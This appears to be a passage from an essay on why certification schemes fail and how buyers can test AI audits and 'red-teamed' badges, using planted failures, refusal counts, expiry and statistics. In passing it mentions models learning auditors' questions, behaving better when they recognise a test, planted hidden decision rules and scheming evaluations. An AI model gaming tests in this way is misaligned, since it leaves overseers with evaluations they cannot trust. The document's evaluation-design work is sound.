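| TRUSTe's privacy seals | All four points | Sites vouched for themselves against narrow rules, and TRUSTe rarely revoked a seal | Another company's ratings of half a million websites |
| Energy Star labels | Weak test | Officials took applicants' figures on trust | 20 invented products |
| US airport screening | Weak test, little notice | Screeners missed weapons, and few people saw the results of undercover tests | Undercover inspectors, then leaks to journalists |
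| Gujarat's pollution audits | Weak test, no reporting | Auditors in the plants' pay skipped measurements or wrote down passing figures | A second team that repeated the readings |
| Delve's security reports (alleged) | Weak test | Auditors' conclusions existed before the evidence did | A leak that let outsiders compare 494 reports |
| Tamper seals | Weak test | Intruders could open and reclose a seal without leaving a sign that inspectors recognised | Specialists who defeated all 244 seals they studied |
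| DigiNotar's web certificates | Weak test, little notice | The company missed a false certificate, and its server answered "good" when browsers asked about it | An extra check that Chrome ran on Google's own sites |
| AI audits with known questions | Weak test | Models learned the auditor's questions | New questions from the same source |
| New York's hiring-software audits | No reporting | Employers decided for themselves whether the law applied to them | State officials who checked 32 companies |

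In every case, the exposure came from information the issuer had not volunteered. Weak tests appear in eight of the nine cases, but this probably overstates their role relative to other causes. Outsiders can readily expose weak tests with fake products and repeated measurements, but they have much less to find when an auditor discovers a fault and agrees to keep quiet.

### The eight questions

Published criteria for AI audits mostly describe what a good audit involves. For example, the eight principles of Brundage and colleagues include deep access, continuous monitoring and independent experts. A buyer who can't watch the audit needs questions that only a good issuer can answer. The cases suggest eight such questions. They are a synthesis, not an established standard, and whether they predict false-pass rates is still unproven.

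| Test | Evidence to ask for | An answer that fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the issuer write down beforehand what observation would refute the claim? | A dated plan with a threshold, published or lodged with an outsider before testing | "We take a holistic view of each model" |
| 2. Has the issuer ever refused or withdrawn an attestation, and out of how many? | Counts of applications, refusals, withdrawals and changes before approval | "All our clients get there in the end" |
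| 3. What share of planted failures passes? | The number of fakes, who made them, and how many the issuer caught | "Our testers have decades of experience" |
| 4. Would the report read the same for another subject? | Several of the issuer's reports, or the raw evidence for findings that the reader picks | "Our reports follow a standard format" |
| 5. What does the auditor lose by reporting failure, and who rechecks the work? | Who chose and paid the auditor, their other business together, and the results of random rechecks | "Our auditor is independent" |
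| 6. If nobody acts, does the attestation lapse or persist? | An expiry date and the checks that renewal requires | "It stays valid unless we withdraw it" |
| 7. Does it apply to the version in use? | A fingerprint of the model and a list of the instructions, tools and filters in place during the test | "It covers our whole model family" |
| 8. Can the reader see a failure without the issuer's help, and does anything then stop? | A public list of current, failed and lapsed attestations, and software or contract terms that act on it | "Email us to check a certificate" |

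### Deciding in advance what counts as failure

An issuer that decides what counts as failure after seeing the results can usually find an interpretation that passes. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, Liu and Yang (2026) avoided this by fixing the rules for judging an AI auditor's answers before the first run and having a program apply them. They trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare, planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, and mixed these with eight clean models. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, then looked for problems using only the models' predictions.

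The researchers expected at most 10% of the auditor's problem reports to fail a check against the model, but 60% of the reports that could be checked failed. A later analysis showed that most of the failed reports described real but small effects, and only 15% of the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. The 15% may be the fairer figure, but readers can see that the researchers added this analysis after they had the results.

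In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) wants AI developers to register the harms they will test for, the rate they hope to detect, the sampling method and the decision rule. Kaur also offers a 22-field template for reporting a clean result. Across nine public disclosures, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

A written threshold is still a weak safeguard if almost any subject would meet it. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) applies Mayo's stricter principle by using a test designed so that an algorithm without the claimed property will probably fail.

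A record of refusals shows whether the issuer ever applies its threshold. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) examines Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as card terminals. Commercial laboratories test the products, and a government body can revoke the licence of a laboratory that does poor work. The researchers knew of no laboratory that had lost its licence.

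Some issuers could publish much better figures. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) describes a statistical certificate for language models that can decline to answer questions. The researchers ran the whole certification procedure 100 times for each model. It issued a certificate in 18 to 68 of those runs, depending on the model and the type of certificate, and at most 6% of the issued certificates were wrong on fresh data. A buyer can use those two figures to judge how hard the certificate is to get and how often it is wrong.

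### Catching planted failures for the right reason

Unlike refusals, planted failures show whether an issuer turns away the right applicants, at least for the kinds of fault that someone thought to plant. They also expose a check that does nothing, one of five faults that *Auditing the Audit* (2026) describes in software for checking AI benchmarks.

Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models with a known dangerous ability, but almost none report how often their testing procedure brings that ability out. They also need to run the procedure on acceptable models. Suppose a team of testers gets harmful answers from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result is then nine times as likely for an acceptable model as for a dangerous one (90% against 10%). If the team instead gets harmful answers from 85% of acceptable models, the ratio drops to 1.5 (15% against 10%),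 even though its success rate on dangerous models is still 90%.

An issuer that rejected everything would catch every planted failure, so a catch should count only if the issuer names the actual fault. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 AI models review correct and faulty versions of computer-chip design code. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the faulty designs but gave the right reason for only 41%.

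A single detection rate can also hide large differences between kinds of fault. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their auditing agent summaries of automated conversations with a model, it detected the model's excessive deference to users more often (in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but detected a planted concern for animal welfare less often (in 37 of 64, down from 60). An issuer should therefore publish a separate detection rate for each kind of planted failure.

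### How many planted failures are enough

The formula that puts an upper limit on a model's success rate also works for an issuer's false-pass rate. To be 95% confident that this rate is below 10%, a buyer needs the issuer to catch so many fakes in a row, *n*, that an issuer with a rate of 10% would do so at most 5% of the time:

0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4

The issuer therefore has to catch 29 out of 29. For a limit of 5%, the same calculation gives ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4, which rounds up to 59 out of 59. Factories use this formula to decide how many items to inspect, and Quality Digest also gives 59 for 95% confidence that at least 95% of a product conforms.

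By this standard, GAO's 20 fake products were too few to show that Energy Star's checks were reliable. Even if officials had caught all 20, their false-pass rate could still have been as high as 14%.

A perfect score is a harsh requirement for a good issuer. One with a true false-pass rate of 2% would catch all 29 only 56% of the time, and all 59 only 30% of the time. Using more fakes makes it possible to allow a miss or two:

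| Misses allowed | Planted failures needed to show a rate below 10% | Needed to show a rate below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 |

The issuer's examiners have to choose the row before they start. If they plan for 29 fakes, see one miss, and then extend the test to 46, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

The fakes also have to be independent, because a buyer learns little more from 29 variations on one trick than from the trick itself. Under a standard correction that Kaur uses, 60 fakes in six families of ten count as about 32 independent ones if results within a family have a correlation of 0.1. In Liu and Yang's experiment, the auditor examined each flawed model three times and the three runs always agreed, so the 72 runs counted as 24. The auditor found the planted flaw in 96% of the models, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 80% to 99%.

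Red-teamers, who look for a model's faults by attacking it as a criminal might, create a similar problem. A tester who sends 100 prompts and adapts each one to the last reply has made one attempt, not 100. Kaur warns that this miscount is the most likely way to misuse the formulas in the evaluator's favour.

### Copied reports and dependent auditors

People could compare Delve's reports only because of a leak, but a reader with a single report can still replace the subject's name with a competitor's and ask which sentences would become false. If none would, the report contains no findings about the subject. Identical descriptions of method are harmless and make reports easier to compare, but the results and evidence should differ.

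Readers can compare an auditor's reports only if they know who the auditor is. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, some AI developers' system cards mentioned outside evaluators without naming them.

An unnamed auditor also has less to lose. Under Common Criteria, the vendor chooses and pays the laboratory, and Murdoch and colleagues report that strict laboratories complained of losing business. A government body is supposed to review the laboratory's findings before it issues a certificate. However, the British banks' trade body ran its own scheme, which skipped this review and described card terminals as "Common Criteria evaluated". One of these, the Ingenico i3300, was so poorly protected that a criminal could record customers' PINs by cutting a small hole in the case and hooking a paperclip onto a wire. The researchers asked which laboratory had evaluated it but could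 not find out, so nobody could threaten that laboratory's licence.

Outsiders can sometimes recheck an issuer's work without its permission. *sec-certs* (2023) describes software that matches Common Criteria certificates with a US database of known security flaws, so anyone can look for certified products that may be vulnerable. The software can't find unpublished flaws, but the evaluation laboratories don't control its results.

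### Expiry, versions and consequences

An expiry date is useful only if it arrives while people still rely on the product. Certificates for card terminals do expire, but Murdoch and colleagues say the maker has probably stopped selling the terminal by then. They also suggest retesting whenever criminals become more capable. An AI model could be retested when someone discovers a jailbreak that works on many similar models.

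A test is also worthless if the system in use isn't the one that passed. Some American garages get a polluting car through its emissions test by testing a cleaner car in its place. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) reports that a covert audit in Salt Lake City in 2001 found nearly 10% of garages substituting one car for another. An AI developer could similarly submit a more cautious version of its model than the one it deploys.

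A genuine test may also cover too little of the product. The IBM 4758, a device that protects banks' cryptographic keys, had layers of mesh and sensors to detect tampering, and its hardware received the highest certification available. The evaluation left out the software that enforced the banks' own security rules. An attack through that software could extract the keys without disturbing the hardware. An AI certification would have the same gap if it covered a model's weights but not its instructions, tools and filters.

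AI products also change more often than most certification schemes are designed for. *SoK* (2026), a review of how Common Criteria evaluations fail, notes that researchers have found critical flaws in products with high-level certificates. It also argues that certifying one fixed configuration at one point in time is hard to reconcile with continuous software updates and AI components. Brundage and colleagues report that AI companies frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors the access they need to reassess the risk.

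The people who need to know that an attestation has failed may have had no part in the certification. Banks have asked courts to accept certification as evidence against customers who dispute a payment, often while withholding the certification report. With a public register, these customers could at least check whether the payment terminal's certificate was in force. But most people never consult a register, so a failure should also stop something automatically, as an expired web certificate does.

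### A badge that reads "independently red-teamed"

Suppose that a chatbot's website carries the badge "Independently red-teamed". The developer hired a security firm for three weeks, received a private report and put up the badge. It fails all eight tests, but a stricter scheme could replace it:

| Test | Original badge | Redesigned badge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refutation | Nothing in writing | The claim is that the chatbot helps with fewer than 1% of requests for working malware; one success in 299 new requests means failure |
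| 2. Refusals | The firm keeps no count | A public register lists every application, including failures and abandoned tests |
| 3. Planted failures | Nobody has tried any | Outsiders submitted 59 flawed chatbots in disguise, and the firm caught them all |
| 4. Copying | Every client gets the same letter | Each report gives counts and evidence, and a regulator can compare all the firm's reports |
| 5. Incentives | The developer chose and paid the firm, and may hire it again | A central pool pays a fixed fee and assigns the firm at random; another firm repeats one test in five |
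| 6. Expiry | No date | The badge lapses after 90 days without a new test |
| 7. Version | "Our AI" | The badge covers one fingerprint and one list of instructions, tools and filters, and any change suspends it |
| 8. Visibility | A picture on the developer's website | Customers' software checks the register daily and cuts off a chatbot without a valid badge |

The register needs more than two entries. A certification scheme for AI research agents in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026) has four: pass, refuted, inconclusive and not evaluated. With these, a buyer could tell a chatbot that failed from one that nobody had tested. Only a pass would keep the redesigned badge in force.

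The chance of a visible failure is the chance that someone detects a false claim, times the chance that someone then reports it, times the chance that a user notices the report. The original badge is literally true, because somebody did red-team the chatbot, but suppose that readers take it to make the same malware claim. Suppose also that the firm would detect a false claim half the time, that the finding would have a 10% chance of being published, and that 20% of users would then see it.

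For the redesigned badge, the 59 catches put the false-pass rate for planted flaws below 5%, with 95% confidence. Real flaws may be harder to find. On 42 chip designs for which Mahmud had both kinds of bug, the AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs, about three times the 9 of 504 planted bugs they missed. Tripling the 5% gives a false-pass rate of 15%, or a detection rate of 85%. The reporting rate might reach 95%, since the badge lapses if the firm says nothing, and the notice rate might reach 90%, since software does the checking.

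| Badge | Detection | Reporting | Notice | Chance of a visible failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 10% | 20% | 1% |
| Original, with better testing only | 85% | 10% | 20% | 1.7% |
| Original, with better reporting and notice only | 50% | 95% | 90% | 43% |
| Redesigned | 85% | 95% | 90% | 73% |

If safe chatbots never fail by mistake, a buyer who starts out 90% confident that a chatbot is safe and sees no failure can raise that confidence to 90.1% with the original badge and to 97% with the redesigned one.

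Most of these inputs are guesses, and the detection rate is based on a ratio from chip design, but the gap between the badges doesn't depend on the exact values. Doubling all three of the original badge's probabilities would raise its result to only 8%. Doubling the failure rate of each step in the redesigned scheme would still leave a 50% chance of a visible failure.

### Issuers that prepare and customers that leave

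Issuers who know the eight tests can game them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* recounts how Volkswagen fitted its cars with devices that detected when a car was probably being tested and changed how it behaved. Similarly, an issuer could refuse a few hopeless applicants each year so that it has refusals to show, or use software to vary the wording of its reports.

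Refusal counts and wording are therefore the easiest evidence to fake. Planted failures are harder to prepare for if outsiders make new ones each time and don't announce what kind they are. The instructions for Liu and Yang's auditor named the three kinds of problem to look for, so its 96% success rate doesn't show how often it would find other kinds.

Competition between testers is a more serious difficulty. Bennett and colleagues studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 garages in New York State, where customers choose who tests their cars. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and each extra competitor added to the leniency, up to about the sixth. These garages were also more likely to lose the customers they failed. New garages were especially lenient when they faced competition. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York had estimated that testers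 fraudulently passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed.

The study was not randomised, but the researchers thought differences between the cars were very unlikely to explain the result. If AI developers can choose among badges, a strict one will probably lose applicants in the same way. It needs support from organisations that gain from strictness, such as insurers, large buyers or a regulator that assigns the auditors.

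In New York, competition led to significantly more leniency for the cars whose test results were easiest to manipulate. A test that is hard to fake should therefore reduce the leniency that competition causes, even where developers still choose their issuer.

### Unrealistic fakes and false alarms

Mahmud suggests that planted bugs are easier to spot than real ones because they often change a single visible symbol, while a real bug sits in code that looks right throughout. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) mentions a cruder sign in some planted bugs, which had obviously computer-generated variable names.

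Planting a flaw in an AI model can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined 80 published models with a hidden rule for making decisions. The models reached 86% of the original model's score in ordinary conversation, but only 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning looked. A different training method largely repaired the damage.

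The damage can also make the flaw harder to find. One tool that reads a model's internal activity tended to work better on models that had stayed closer to the original, so a badly planted flaw can make an auditor look worse than it is. Examiners should check that a model with a planted flaw behaves normally in other respects before using it. They should also include faults that arose by accident. Most of Mahmud's real bugs were mistakes that AI models had made while writing code for benchmark tasks.

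A stricter issuer will also raise more false alarms. Across Mahmud's main set of designs, the 12 AI reviewers rejected correct code 325 times and missed a bug 59 times. GPT-4.1 missed only 2% of the bugs but rejected 59% of the correct designs. If an issuer with those rates examined 900 safe products and 100 unsafe ones, it would fail about 529 of the safe ones and 98 of the unsafe ones, so five in six of its refusals would be mistakes. A pass would still be good evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of about 23. But few developers of safe products would pay for such a test, and buyers would learn to ignore failures.

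Even the redesigned badge would make some mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 products were unsafe, and the badge failed 85% of those and 5% of the safe ones, it would fail 130 products. About a third of these failures (45) would be false alarms, and a false alarm could needlessly cut off a hospital's chatbot. The issuer could retest quickly with new requests and show "inconclusive" in the register meanwhile, and customers could decide in advance which uses to suspend until the result arrives.

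### Refusals that happen before the application

A low refusal rate can mean that weak applicants dropped out early. Critics called the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court a rubber stamp for the government surveillance requests it rules on in secret. KBIA (2013) reported that the court confirmed it approved 99% of wiretap applications. In a letter to the Senate, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (2013) objected that this figure left out applications the government had changed or held back, often after a hint that a judge would refuse them. The court had started to count the changes, and over three months they were substantive in 24.4% of cases.

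The published statistics now include some of this earlier stage. For 2025, the Department of Justice reports 157 proposed orders granted, 82 modified, 15 denied in part and three applications denied in full. These numbers include changes between the first and final versions, and applications the government withdrew after learning that the court would not grant them. The court denied only about 1% in full, but it modified or denied 39% in some way.

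An AI certifier could publish the same kind of count, with a description of what changed. Without it, a reader can't distinguish a certifier that fixes problems early from one that approves everybody. Fishery certification has this gap. Before applying to the Marine Stewardship Council, a fishery can ask for a quick preliminary audit. The *Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) pre-assessment report database* contains 276 public audit reports from 2009 to 2023 but none of the confidential ones, so outsiders can't tell how many fisheries gave up after a bad result.

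### Catastrophes too rare to test

Some claims may never be tested in a way that could refute them. Kaur compares a model that causes harm at a certain rate with one that does so half as often, and asks how many clean trials would double the odds in favour of the safer model. It takes 138 if the higher rate is 1%, but more than 100,000 if that rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

Engineers usually demand far lower failure rates where a failure could be catastrophic. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* includes a counter-argument that the usual standard is around one failure in a billion, and that no known method can demonstrate this by testing a system from the outside alone. By the rule of three, it would take about three billion trials without a failure. The paper also finds that only two of the five evaluations in Google DeepMind's safety case meaningfully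 support the claim that the model lacks the dangerous abilities.

More skilful testing can help. If a red-team campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, one clean result provides as much evidence as about 4,400 routine prompts would for a harm that occurs once in 1,000. But those success rates have to be measured on planted models, and they will be too optimistic if the real model recognises the test and behaves better during it.

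For harms too rare to test for, Kaur thinks developers should state that clean results can't certify the model and name the other evidence they rely on. The redesigned badge could cover malware requests, which testers can make by the hundred, and show "not evaluated" for a catastrophe that no feasible number of trials could rule out. An issuer could also attest to whether a safeguard against the catastrophe works, which is easier to test. For example, testers could plant sabotage attempts and check whether a monitoring system catches them.
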